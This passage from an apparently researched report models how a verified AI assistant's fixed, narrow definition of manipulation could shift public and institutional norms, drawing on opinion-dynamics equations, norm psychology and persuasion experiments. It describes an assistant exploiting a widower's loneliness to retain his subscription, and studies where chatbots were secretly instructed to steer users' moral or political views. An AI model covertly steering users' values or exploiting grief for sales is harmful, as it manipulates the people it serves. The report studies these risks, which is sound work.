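and the second at the same distance on the other side of zero. If the groups have no contact with each other and no constitution, each ends up exactly where its own conditions favour. With α_const = 0.05 and still no contact, they settle at +0.5 and −0.5. Contact at the default strength without a constitution would bring them to +0.33 and −0.33, and both together to +0.25 and −0.25. The constitution therefore makes people who have never met more alike, because their assistants all have it in common.

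The paper places the constitution halfway between the groups to simplify the algebra. But a harm definition can lie to one side of the whole public, for example if it permits appeals to loneliness that nearly everyone considers manipulative. All the groups then move in the same direction, towards the definition, and the question is how far they go.

### What changes when the definition never learns

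A verified system goes further than a system with a constitution because its harm definition does not depend on the user's values at all. M therefore equals C at every step. The paper does not work through this case in full, so the calculations in the rest of this section are original unless attributed to a source. They use the paper's equations for V and E, and some add a term.

As in the earlier examples, the definition is at 0 and the public starts at 1. The environment also starts at 1, so people's original norm suits their circumstances. AI influence is 0.1 and the learning weight is 0.05, the paper's defaults. Contact between people can be left out, since Tomašev and colleagues prove that it does not affect the average when everybody shares the same environment and the same influence from assistants. This leaves

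change in V = 0.1(0 − V) + 0.05(E − V).

If E stays at 1, the two terms cancel at V = 1/3 and V stops changing. Public norms move two-thirds of the way to the fixed definition within a few dozen steps and then stop, however long the system stays in use. People have become much more tolerant of the assistant's appeals, but they keep experiencing the downsides.

Now suppose that institutions follow the public at a rate of 0.01, so that

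change in E = 0.01(V − E).

Regulators stop pursuing complaints that few people make, and firms stop training staff to avoid sales talk that few people mind. V and E can no longer settle partway. E stops changing only when it equals V, but then only the assistant still pulls on V, and that pull is zero only at 0, the definition. Both therefore tend to the definition. V first drops to about a third of E, and then the two decline together at about 0.0065 per step, the magnitude of the smaller root of s² + 0.16s + 0.001 = 0. Their remaining distance from the definition halves about every 106 steps.

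Some injuries do not depend on opinion. The widower who keeps a subscription he cannot afford runs short of money whether or not anybody calls the sales talk manipulative. If enough people suffer in this way, institutions will have to deal with the consequences, whatever the public thinks. A pull on E back towards 1, also at a rate of 0.01, can represent this:

change in E = 0.01(V − E) + 0.01(1 − E).

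V then settles at 0.2 and E at 0.6. The public ends up closer to the definition than it did with a fixed environment, because institutions have also moved towards it, but neither the public nor the institutions reach it.

| Steps | V if E stays at 1 | V if E follows the public | E if it follows the public | V if injuries also act on E | E if injuries also act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
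| 50 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Long run | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

For the first 50 steps, V looks much the same under all three assumptions. A survey at that point would show that the public had moved most of the way to the definition, but not whether the movement was about to stop. Data on the environment, such as how regulators and firms treat complaints, would be more informative.

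The assumptions also differ in what would happen if the developer withdrew the system. With a fixed environment, or one that injuries act on, the public would return to 1. If institutions only follow the public and the system were withdrawn after 100 steps, V and E would converge just below 0.5. Nothing would then bring them back to where they started, because the original norm existed only in people's opinions and in institutions that copied them, and the system would have changed both.

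Public norms can converge on the definition even when the assistant's influence is weak. If α is 0.001, a hundredth of its default, and E stays at 1, the public barely moves, settling at 0.98. But if institutions follow the public, V and E still tend to the definition, with the gap halving about every 4,200 steps. People who never use the assistant can also converge on the definition. This happens if they make up half the public and learn from the same institutions as everyone else, because those institutions respond to the half that uses it.

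A fixed definition can also hold back outside forces that favour a different norm. Suppose everyone already agrees with the definition, so V and E start at 0, and new conditions then push the environment away from it by 0.002 per step. If the public followed the environment and AI had no influence, E would keep moving indefinitely at 83 per cent of that speed. With the fixed definition in use, E stops at 0.3 and V at 0.1, so society would keep a norm that no longer suited it.

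### Why one fixed point wins and two produce a compromise

These results match a known pattern in research on opinion dynamics. In the simplest models, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of other people's. A "stubborn" agent influences others but never changes its own opinion. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), if stubborn agents influence everybody else, directly or through others, their opinions fully determine everyone's final opinion. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) reaches a similar result for a model in which people can also be partly stubborn. Each final opinion is a weighted average of the stubborn agents' initial opinions, so if there is only one stubborn agent, everyone eventually agrees with it.

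A fixed harm definition acts as a stubborn agent, meaning one whose position never changes. When institutions follow the public, it is the only stubborn agent, so public norms converge on it however many people disagreed at first. An environment that stays at 1, or a steady supply of injuries that people feel whatever they believe, acts as a second stubborn agent. Public norms then settle between 0 and 1, at a point that depends on the weights. They converge fully on the definition only where nothing outside opinion keeps them away from it.

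Convergence can still be nearly complete, however. If injuries draw the environment back at a rate of only 0.001, E settles at 0.13 and V at 0.04, which no ordinary survey could distinguish from full agreement. At a rate of 0.05, E settles at 0.88 and V at 0.29. So it matters a good deal whether victims can trace an injury to its cause and whether anybody keeps records of such injuries.

*Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2006) adds a pull from outside opinion, the truth, to a model in which everybody exchanges opinions but only some people actively seek the truth. Its "Funnel theorem" states that consensus on the truth follows under rather weak conditions on the exchange. If injuries play the part of the truth, a few people who notice them could keep everyone else informed. But a definition that never changes and influences everybody is a second fixed point,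 and opinions pulled towards two fixed points usually settle on a compromise between them.

### How well the assumptions hold up

Tomašev and colleagues chose all the parameter values to explore what the model can do, rather than estimating them from data. They present the model as a way to generate hypotheses for richer simulations and real studies. A step has no fixed length, so the 106 steps could be 106 weeks or 106 years. The 1/3 depends only on the ratio of α to w_learn, which is 2 by default. If people learned twice as much from experience as from the assistant, V would settle at 0.67 instead.

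The equations are linear, so a person twice as far from the assistant's position moves twice as far towards it. Some experiments on people support this. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, asked 89 students in Groningen for their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, showed them the opinion of one other person, and asked again. Across 617 exchanges, the shift towards the other person grew roughly in proportion to the initial distance. On their estimates, a student who began 50 points away moved about 10 points, and one who began 100 points away moved about 21. However, according to *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, later research on persuasion found a linear relationship only at small distances. As the distance grew, opinion change peaked and then fell. If this is right, a definition close to public opinion would attract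 the public more effectively than a plainly outrageous one.

The assumption that influence never wears off is more doubtful. In a second experiment, Takács and colleagues let 100 students interact in pairs and found that a second round of influence moved opinions far less than the first, which they note calls constant weights into question. In the model, the assistant exerts the same influence at step 500 as at step 1, and complete convergence depends on its influence persisting. If α shrank so quickly that its sum over all future steps was finite, V and E would meet somewhere short of the definition and stay there. But the experiment lasted an hour and concerned the opinion of a stranger. An assistant that deals with someone daily in new situations may keep getting new chances to influence them.

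The model also leaves out any influence from people's earlier views. An older model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, ties each person's opinion partly to their initial view, and survey evidence favours something similar. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions that the US General Social Survey put to the same people three times, about two years apart. Most questions appeared in three separate panels, so they had 536 sets of answers. In 71 per cent, the answers fitted a model in which people vary around a fixed personal baseline. A model in which changes last did better in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. Their method tends to favour the lasting-change model if even a few people show such change, which makes the result more striking.

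The outcome changes if each person's original norm acts as a baseline, drawing them back towards 1 with a weight of 0.05. V and E then settle at 1/3 even when institutions only follow the public. The previous section identified this reference point as the crux, and the survey evidence suggests that many adults have one, but that evidence covers only about four years at a time. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer-running panels that people's attitudes and values do change after major transitions in their lives. Baselines are also lost when the people who hold them die. The DeepMind simulations keep the same people throughout, so they leave out generational replacement, as their authors acknowledge. If each new generation forms its baseline from the norms it grows up with, the definition is again the only fixed point, and convergence resumes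 at the pace of generational turnover.

People can also stop using an assistant they disagree with. Tomašev and colleagues describe trust, use and influence as reinforcing one another, but their equation for V holds usage constant, so a loss of trust does not reduce the assistant's influence. This makes little difference when the assistant learns, since M stays close to V, but a great deal when a fixed definition starts a full unit away from the public. At that distance, the paper's formula implies that people would delegate only 0.7 per cent of what they could. If influence fell in proportion and E stayed at 1, V would settle at about 0.985 instead of 0.33. If institutions followed the public, V and E would still converge on the definition, but E would take several hundred steps to fall halfway, compared with about 110 when usage is constant.

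The freedom to leave could therefore protect the public for a long time, as long as people can recognise the disagreement and have somewhere else to go. The widower can cancel his subscription to a companion, but he cannot choose which assistant his bank or landlord uses. If one regulator or dominant supplier imposed a definition on a whole industry, the situation would be closer to the model's assumption of constant use.

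Another of the paper's extensions works in the opposite direction. If people learn about the world partly through their assistants, the environment they see is a mixture of E and M. When the assistant's share of that mixture is one half and E stays at 1, the fixed definition lowers V to 1/6 instead of 1/3. An assistant would have this effect, without stating anything false, if it summarised news about sales practices and used its own definition to decide which complaints were about manipulation.

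The greatest difficulty is the meaning of E. In the basic model, E is what works under given material and social conditions. In the extension with double stagnation, E also follows public opinion, at a rate called institutional responsiveness. For some norms, such as which side of the road to drive on, what works and what the public favours are nearly the same, because the best rule is whichever one other people follow. For manipulation, they can differ. Public opinion may change how a court views high-pressure selling without changing how much money lonely people lose to it.

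Where institutions settle depends on whether injuries influence them or the public directly. Suppose people split their learning weight of 0.05 equally between what institutions expect, which follows public opinion, and direct experience of injury, which stays at 1. V settles at 0.2, as it did when injuries acted on institutions, but institutions now also settle at 0.2 rather than 0.6. Courts and regulators can therefore stay stricter than the public if they respond to evidence of injury, but they end up exactly as permissive as the public if they respond only to opinion.

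In the model, E is also the right target by construction, since utility is highest there. The paper acknowledges that an environment can change for the worse, for example if protections for human rights erode, and that holding people to older values might then do good. A fixed definition might also do good if the public's original norm was the mistaken one.

Finally, α is always positive, so in the model the assistant can attract opinions but never repel them. Takács and colleagues found no general shift away from other people's opinions, even when they tried to make participants dislike each other. Velez and Liu (2025), in *Confronting Core Issues*, note that recent studies have rarely observed such backfire, though people may react differently to a standard that an authority imposes on them. α also combines several things, including how consistently the assistant acts on its values, how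 convincingly it talks and how much people rely on it, but verification would guarantee only the consistency.

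## Why might people take over a standard that machines apply?

In the simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, the number α sets how strongly an assistant's values influence a person's. The equations work whatever causes that influence, so they do not explain why it would occur. The widower's assistant makes truthful appeals to loneliness evening after evening, but it never argues that such appeals are acceptable. If people come to accept its definition of manipulation, something other than argument must be the cause.

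Philosophers have described several ways people might adopt standards from older technologies. Psychologists have run experiments on one of them, in which people see that a practice is common and come to think it is right. There is much less evidence on whether people would be more likely to adopt a standard if a machine were proven to meet it.

### Six ways a technology can change moral beliefs

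A taxonomy from the philosophy of technology lists six ways a technology can change people's moral beliefs and behavior. It can change the options people have, the burdens of choosing among them, the relationships open to them, what they expect within a relationship, who has power in it, and how they perceive a situation. The taxonomy leaves open whether right and wrong themselves change. It is based on historical cases and philosophical argument, so it can suggest how a shift might happen but not how large it would be.

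New options raise questions that nobody had to answer before. The mechanical ventilator let doctors keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, so somebody had to decide whether surgeons could take organs from it. Similarly, a firm with a hundred thousand subscribers could not have paid staff to remember whose wife had died, but with the assistant it can appeal to each customer's particular grief. The definition of harm already contains an answer to whether this is allowed. The firm may do it as long as the appeal is true and hides nothing the customer asked about.

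A norm can weaken when the consequences that supported it change. On one estimate, contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from more than 85 per cent to below 5 per cent, and the taboo on sex outside marriage faded. The stigma of having a child outside marriage then faded too, partly because some people who followed the new norm had children anyway. A human seller who mentioned a customer's dead wife to stop the customer from cancelling a subscription would risk an angry reply, and might feel ashamed. The assistant makes the same appeal without facing either consequence. If people got used to such appeals from subscription services, they might also start to tolerate them from charities and political parties, which the developer never considered.

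Two further mechanisms concern relationships. First, technology can create new kinds of relationships that have no settled rules, such as the widower's with a companion that talks to him every night and also sells him its own subscription. A friend may bring up a birthday in a way that a salesman may not, and there is no custom for which of the two he should treat the companion as. Second, technology can change expectations in existing relationships. Once most people carried phones, many employers expected quick replies to email at any hour. The widower's daughter might similarly come to expect him to shroff an assistant's emotional appeal, as she expects him to ignore junk mail. But the expectation of quick replies also produced a backlash, and some countries have passed laws restricting out-of-hours messages from employers.

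Shifts in power can favour the customer. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car dealers before and after customers could buy through the internet. In the old showrooms, salespeople often lied and created false urgency, and customers found it hard to leave. Once customers could compare prices and hang up, the sales staff became more honest. An assistant that knows what a customer fears gives the seller an advantage, but a second assistant working for the customer might point out the appeal to those fears and find a cheaper service.

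The sixth mechanism, perception, is the most closely connected to the definition itself. Ultrasound images presented the foetus as a separate being and a possible patient, although what people concluded from that depended on what they already believed. A harm definition could likewise lead people to picture manipulation as false statements and missing facts. Someone who had learned to look for those two things might read the widower's conversation and find nothing wrong. The other five mechanisms give reasons to expect norms to move, but the email laws and the car dealers show that norms need not move towards what the technology permits.

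### How a concept can change while the rule stays the same

The taxonomy mostly covers what people value and which rules they follow, but technology can also change the concepts people use to state those rules. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, examine the best-known case, the invention of brain death.

Doctors have long held that they may remove organs for transplant only from the dead. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria for death based on the brain. Surgeons could then follow the same rule and take organs from patients on ventilators whose hearts were still beating, and who would have counted as alive a few years before.

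Nickel and colleagues reject the idea that one routine simply replaced another. Ventilators came into use in the early 1950s, and for more than a decade the people working with them did not know what to think. A neurologist who examined comatose patients in 1955 recalled that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance. He replied that defining death was a job for doctors, and two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his answer. Specialists who met in 1966 could not agree on whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing it only to make transplants easier. The committee's criteria ended much of this uncertainty and quickly became authoritative, although critics have called them philosophically shallow and too convenient for transplant surgery.

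The equivalent rule for assistants would be that an AI system must not manipulate people. Nearly everyone might endorse it both in the year the assistant appears and ten years later. But if "manipulate" had meanwhile come to mean only lying or withholding facts, the rule would forbid less. A survey on whether manipulation is wrong would miss this change. To detect it, researchers would have to show people the widower's conversation and ask what they would call it.

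The brain death case also suggests that people are most open to a new concept when they are uncertain. Nickel and colleagues find that uncertainty starts with those who use a technology or must decide whether to use it, while people who are less involved tend to take fixed positions. Users of the assistant may well be unsure whether a truthful appeal to grief counts as manipulation. If they look for an answer, they will find an exact one that the assistant already applies.

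The parallel is loose in several places. The Harvard committee announced that it was redefining death, so opponents knew what to oppose, whereas users could absorb an assistant's definition without knowing that it has one. Doctors also had to settle what counted as death to treat the next patient, but people can carry on a conversation without classifying it. And the new concept of death may have been an improvement on the old one, so a change in a concept doesn't by itself show that something went wrong.

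A concept can also split. Google Glass, a pair of augmented-reality glasses, gave rise to new ideas of privacy alongside the usual idea of privacy as control over information. If "manipulation" split too, engineers could use the word in the proof's narrow sense while everyone else kept using it as before, so people would still have a word for what happened to the widower.

### From what is common to what people approve

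All these routes depend on people getting used to something. Social psychologists study part of that process, which is how a descriptive norm (what people do) becomes an injunctive norm (what they approve of).

There are two compatible explanations for why people come to see common practices as right. Eriksson and Strimling (2015) treat common behaviour as evidence of what other people accept. It is usually sensible to avoid disapproval, and people probably do not disapprove of what most of them do openly. Tworek and Cimpian point instead to the way people explain regularities. Asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, most think first of something about roses, such as their beauty, and overlook history and advertising. If a practice seems to exist because of its own good qualities, it also seems like something people ought to do. Their five studies, with 629 children and adults, supported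 this account.

People appear to associate "common" strongly with "moral". Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015), in *Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms*, found a close connection using the implicit association test, which uses the speed at which people sort words into categories to estimate how closely they connect two ideas. In further experiments, participants inferred what people should do from what people do, and vice versa, and mixed up the two kinds of statement when recalling them.

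In nine experiments reported in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) consistently found that people judged both selfish and generous acts to be more moral when the acts were common than when they were rare. Björn Lindström suggested in a statement from Karolinska Institutet (2017) that this could explain why moral attitudes change over time.

Comparing how people respond to common and rare behaviour doesn't show which of the two changes their judgement, or whether they change their own minds or only their idea of what others think. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot and five main studies, with 2,671 people in all, designed to separate these possibilities. In the main studies, participants read short scenes in which somebody did something such as talk in a library,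 cheat in a test or steal a colleague's lunch. They rated each behaviour on scales from 0 to 100, answered about ten trivia questions as a distraction, and then read the scenes again with one new fact. Half learned that 80 per cent of the people in the scene did it, and half that 20 per cent did. The researchers then measured how far each person's ratings had moved.

The table gives the average change for undesirable behaviours across the five main studies, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary).

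| What participants rated | After learning that the behaviour was common | After learning that it was uncommon |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most people approve of it | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral other people think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not clearly different from zero) |
| How moral they themselves think it is | +0.007 (not clearly different from zero) | −0.08 |
| How likely they would be to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

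People who learned that a bad behaviour was common came to think that others approved of it far more than they had thought before, but their own moral judgement did not change on average. They judged behaviours that turned out to be rare slightly more strictly, which is enough to make common behaviour look more moral than rare behaviour when researchers compare the two.

Participants' responses also depended on the type of behaviour. Their own judgements of cheating and breaches of convention softened a little when they learned that the behaviour was common. Their judgements of stealing, mockery and malicious rumours, which the researchers classed as harms, did not soften and if anything hardened. Information about frequency also had a smaller effect on how much approval people expected from others for harms, but only by about 3 points out of 100 compared with unfair acts and 6 compared with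 breaches of convention. The spread of appeals to loneliness should therefore do little to change the views of people who see them as a harm, while people who see them as a matter of sales etiquette are more likely to come to accept them.

The experiments lasted under half an hour and gave people one sentence about a familiar behaviour, so they cannot rule out a slow change over years of exposure. All the participants came from an American online marketplace for small tasks. Broader evidence comes from *the European Values Study*, which asked more than 35,000 people in 31 countries how common and how justifiable they thought eight questionable behaviours were, such as cheating on taxes. According to *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*, those who thought a behaviour was more common tended to find it more justifiable. But people who see nothing wrong with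 dodging taxes may assume for that reason that everyone does it. The association was weaker among religious people, which fits the idea that a fixed outside authority keeps some people's norms stable.

A rival theory holds that norms change because of arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, and that how common a behavior is matters much less. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) tests this theory on 33 moral issues, using survey trends from 94 societies. If the theory is right, an assistant's daily conduct matters less than the arguments people can make for and against it, and "it made him poorer and more isolated" is a strong argument against the narrow definition of harm.

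Children may be easier to influence than adults. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016), in *So it is, so it shall be*, told children aged 4 to 13 and a group of adults about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed in harmless ways such as the food they ate and the games they played. The children disapproved of a Hibble who behaved like a Glerk, although nobody had told them that Hibbles should behave like other Hibbles. This tendency weakened with age, and the adults did not share it. The University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* reports that it was also weaker when the researchers introduced the characters as individuals rather than group members. If each generation forms its norms partly in childhood, a definition of harm that adults would resist could become established this way. But the study concerned choices about food and games, and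 children can judge harmful acts differently.

None of these experiments tested the effect of machines' behaviour. That matters because a behaviour's being common is evidence of public approval only if it reflects many people's choices. When 80 per cent of colleagues do something, dozens of people have separately decided that it is acceptable, whereas a single developer can decide that every copy of an assistant will make the same kind of appeal. A person who reasoned carefully would infer very little about public approval from a million conversations with that assistant. Whether people do reason like this is unknown. Children might also conclude that assistants should behave as assistants do, without concluding anything about people. Researchers could settle some of this by repeating the scenes from Deutchman and colleagues but telling participants that 80 per cent of AI assistants, rather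 than people, behave in a certain way.

If the results do carry over, the public would believe that everyone else accepts the assistant's appeals, while most people privately still disliked them. McDonald and Crandall (2015) note that attitudes formed under pressure from what others seem to approve of tend to be managed, ambivalent and less genuine. An anonymous survey might therefore find little entrenchment. Yet the widower's daughter would be less likely to complain if she expected to look oversensitive, and regulators respond to the complaints they receive. In the version of the simulation where institutions follow the public, institutions could move towards the definition in response to what people say and leave unsaid, well before private judgement changed. Children growing up under those institutions would see a society that appeared to agree with the definition.

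### The authority of a "proven safe" label

Any widely used assistant could have these effects, verified or not. A proof might strengthen them through the label it makes possible, by helping one definition spread to many systems, by removing visible failures, and by making the definition harder to change.

The label "proven not to manipulate" leaves out the definition φ and the world model M on which the proof depends. People who trust the label therefore accept the definition without seeing it. If they later feel manipulated, they have a reason to doubt their own reaction, because a mathematical proof appears to contradict it.

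Evidence from medicine suggests that people read more into an official approval than it certifies. In a trial with 2,944 American adults, which Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin published in 2011, 39 per cent wrongly believed that the US Food and Drug Administration approves only extremely effective drugs, and 25 per cent that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. A brief explanation partly corrected the mistake. When people had to choose between a drug known only to lower cholesterol and one known to prevent heart attacks, 71 per cent of those given an explanation of the difference chose the second, compared with 59 per cent of those given none.

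That study supports the claim that a label can make people trust a product too much. Entrenchment also requires the label to change what people count as harm. A patient who trusts an approved drug too much still knows that a heart attack is bad for him. There appear to be no experiments on whether a proof about manipulation changes what people count as manipulation, so the claim that it does rests so far on argument alone. To test it, researchers could have everyone read the widower's conversation, telling some that the assistant was proven not to manipulate and others that its developer had tested it. They would then ask separately whether participants would trust the assistant and whether it manipulated the widower.

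The label "proven" could also turn people against the definition, because it is a stronger promise than "tested". A newspaper that printed the widower's conversation under that label might discredit the definition more than years of ordinary complaints about an unverified product would.

### One definition in many systems

Two companies that adopt the same rule in prose will usually apply it somewhat differently, but if they adopt the same formal definition, both use exactly the same standard. A regulator or an industry body can also require that definition of everyone in a single document. Verification therefore makes it easier for assistants from different companies to count the same things as harmful.

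The following calculation, made for this report, uses the equations by Tomašev and colleagues to give a rough idea of how much this could matter. It keeps the earlier settings, with the narrow definition at 0 and the public starting at 1, and assumes that people respond to the average of the assistants they deal with. If half the assistants use the narrow definition and half draw the line where the public originally did, norms settle at 0.67 in a fixed environment, compared with 0.33 when all assistants use the narrow definition. With the same mix, norms settle at 0.5 instead of 0 if institutions follow the public. A second widely used definition thus acts as another fixed point and keeps norms from converging fully on the narrow one, even if no injury ever draws people back.

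The equations leave out another advantage of variety among assistants. If a customer's companion app mentions his bereavement every week but his bank's assistant never does, he can see that such appeals are a choice. He may think they are a natural part of talking to machines if all assistants make them.

A model and an argument support this candidate explanation. In the closest experimental evidence, a study by Roberts and colleagues, children were stricter about a pattern they associated with a group than about one they associated with individuals, but adults were not. Verification is also not necessary for uniformity, since a single company that supplied most of the market with an unverified model would produce it too. Even with verification, several definitions could compete if developers had reasons to differ.

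### Fewer visible failures

An unverified assistant will sometimes lie even if its rules forbid it. Suppose, for illustration, that it lies once in 10,000 conversations and makes a truthful appeal to a user's loneliness once in 100. A million conversations a day would then include 100 lies and 10,000 such appeals. Any of the lies could lead to a complaint, a news story or an inquiry. An investigator who read the records would also find the appeals, and might ask why the rules allow them.

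Now suppose the developer proves that the assistant never lies, and the world model is accurate. The daily number of lies drops to zero, which is a benefit. The number of appeals stays at 10,000, but people lose the events most likely to make them examine those appeals and argue about what manipulation is. The definition could survive simply because nothing calls it into question.

This argument has some historical support. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) examines four episodes of radical moral change and finds that technology can make morally important things visible or invisible, and can stabilise a moral system as well as unsettle it. This is not evidence about verified software, and nobody has measured whether people question a safety standard less when breaches stop.

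The opposite effect is also plausible. Once the lies are gone, truthful appeals become the worst thing an assistant does, and people may start to focus on them. Psychologists have found that concepts of harm often widen to include milder cases. If that pattern holds here, a proof that removed the obvious violations could lead the public to condemn the appeals sooner. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether anyone can still see the appeals. They happen in private conversations with people who are often alone, so without published records the public may not notice them.

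### The cost of changing a verified definition

The fourth possible reason has more to do with the definition than with the public. If a definition is hard to change, it stays in force longer, and public norms have more time to move towards it.

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled a similar problem, in which adopters arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some prefer A and others B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. Suppose that, before counting other adopters, people who prefer B value it 5 units more than A, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 units to its value. Once A is more than 50 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B do better by choosing A, so everyone who comes later chooses it. Arthur showed that one technology or the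 other is certain to take the whole market in this way. Which one does so can depend on who happened to come first, and it need not be the better one.

A harm definition could become more useful as more people adopt it. Developers who use the same one can share proof tools and verified components. Auditors learn how to check it, insurers learn how to price policies based on it, and courts build up decisions about what it means. A developer who switched to a better definition would lose these benefits and have to pay for a new proof.

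Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 developers use an old definition worth 5 units to each of them, plus 0.1 for every developer who uses it. Each therefore gets 15. A better definition is worth 10, plus the same 0.1 per user, minus 2 for the new proof that switching requires. A developer who switches alone gets about 8, so nobody does. If they all switched together, each would get 18. The old definition survives even though every developer would be better off if they all changed, but a regulator could end the deadlock by setting a common date for the change.

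Verification also makes a definition easier to loosen than to tighten. A system that provably satisfies a specification also satisfies any weaker one, given the same world model. If the developer removed withholding facts from its definition of manipulation, the existing proof would still be valid. To add a clause against exploiting bereavement, the developer would have to state formally what that means, change the assistant, which currently does exploit bereavement, and prove the changed system safe, either from scratch or at least wherever the change has an effect. An unverified rule in prose has some of this asymmetry, since a stricter rule also requires retraining and new tests, but it needs no formal statement or proof.

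Economists disagree about how often inferior standards persist. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, but in 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the evidence that its main rival was any better. They also argued more generally that keeping an old standard can be sensible when switching costs more than it gains. Verification might also become easier. If software could produce most of a proof automatically, the main work in adopting a new definition would be agreeing on what it should say.

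Nobody has yet had to re-verify a widely used assistant against a stricter definition of harm, so there are no figures for what it would cost. Even so, this explanation depends less on psychology than the others, because it requires only that proofs are expensive and that developers avoid expense. By itself, however, expense would not change the public's judgement, and people could go on objecting for decades to a definition that was too costly to replace.

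## Do conversations with AI systems change moral judgements, and for how long?

Experiments since 2022 have repeatedly shown that talking with a chatbot can change how people judge a moral case. In two studies from April 2026, the change was still measurable two weeks later. In the longest follow-up, which concerned political attitudes, about a seventh of the effect remained after roughly ten months. In nearly all these experiments, however, the system gave moral advice or argued for a view. The widower's assistant appeals to his loneliness without ever defending those appeals, so the results only partly apply to it.

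### Moral advice and opinionated writing aids

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers favoured the sacrifice in some conversations and opposed it in others. Each participant read one of these answers and then judged a trolley problem. In the "bridge" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a stranger to his death on the track. Among participants who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63 per cent of those who read advice for the sacrifice thought it right to push him, compared with 25 per cent of those who read advice against it. Most people normally reject pushing, so the advice could reverse the majority view.

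The researchers told other participants that the same answers came from a moral advisor, and the advice influenced them to a similar extent. Across both groups, 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But participants' guesses about what they would otherwise have thought depended on which advice they had read, which should not have happened if the 80 per cent were right. The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could correctly identify both the advice and its source. Everyone also received advice, so the figures show the difference between the effects of two opposite answers, but not the size of either effect.

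*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a second experiment, in which half of the 1,269 participants saw ChatGPT's recommendation without its argument. Among participants who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 70 per cent of those who read the argument approved of pushing when the advice was to push, and 27 per cent when the advice was not to. Without the argument, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent. The paper concludes that people find a dilemma uncomfortable and will take almost any advice as a way out of it.

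In other studies, the effect varied with the advice and the decision. According to *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations that gave reasons moved moral judgements about as much as social pressure from other people did, while unexplained recommendations moved them less. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice affected many decisions about as much as an expert's. But decisions based on negative emotions were especially resistant, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

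Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, studied whether an AI system can influence people's views without giving them advice. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested text from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to favour one side. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who wrote with the favourable model said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The effect was small for both the favourable model (d = 0.22) and the critical one (d = 0.19), where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

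Only 10 per cent of participants who already agreed with the slant of the model's suggestions, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it, thought the suggestions were unbalanced. The slant appeared in participants' first sentences and did not grow as they wrote, so the suggestions probably did not persuade them one argument at a time. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that writing a view down may itself have shifted opinions, since people partly infer what they think from what they do.

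None of these experiments checked whether the change lasted.

### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). The participants read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After each scene, they spoke for five minutes with a chatbot, which replied in text, then rated the scene again. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of them rated all eight scenes again.

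For four of the scenes, the chatbot tried to change the participant's mind. It ran on Doubao 1.5 Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, and was told to act as a neutral and empathetic ethics coach and never reveal which way it was steering. If the participant had rated the act above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating points, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance to repair the damage. If the rating was below 5, it raised aggravating ones, such as foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four scenes, the control condition, a chatbot on the same model discussed neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

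| Average immorality rating (1 to 9) | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

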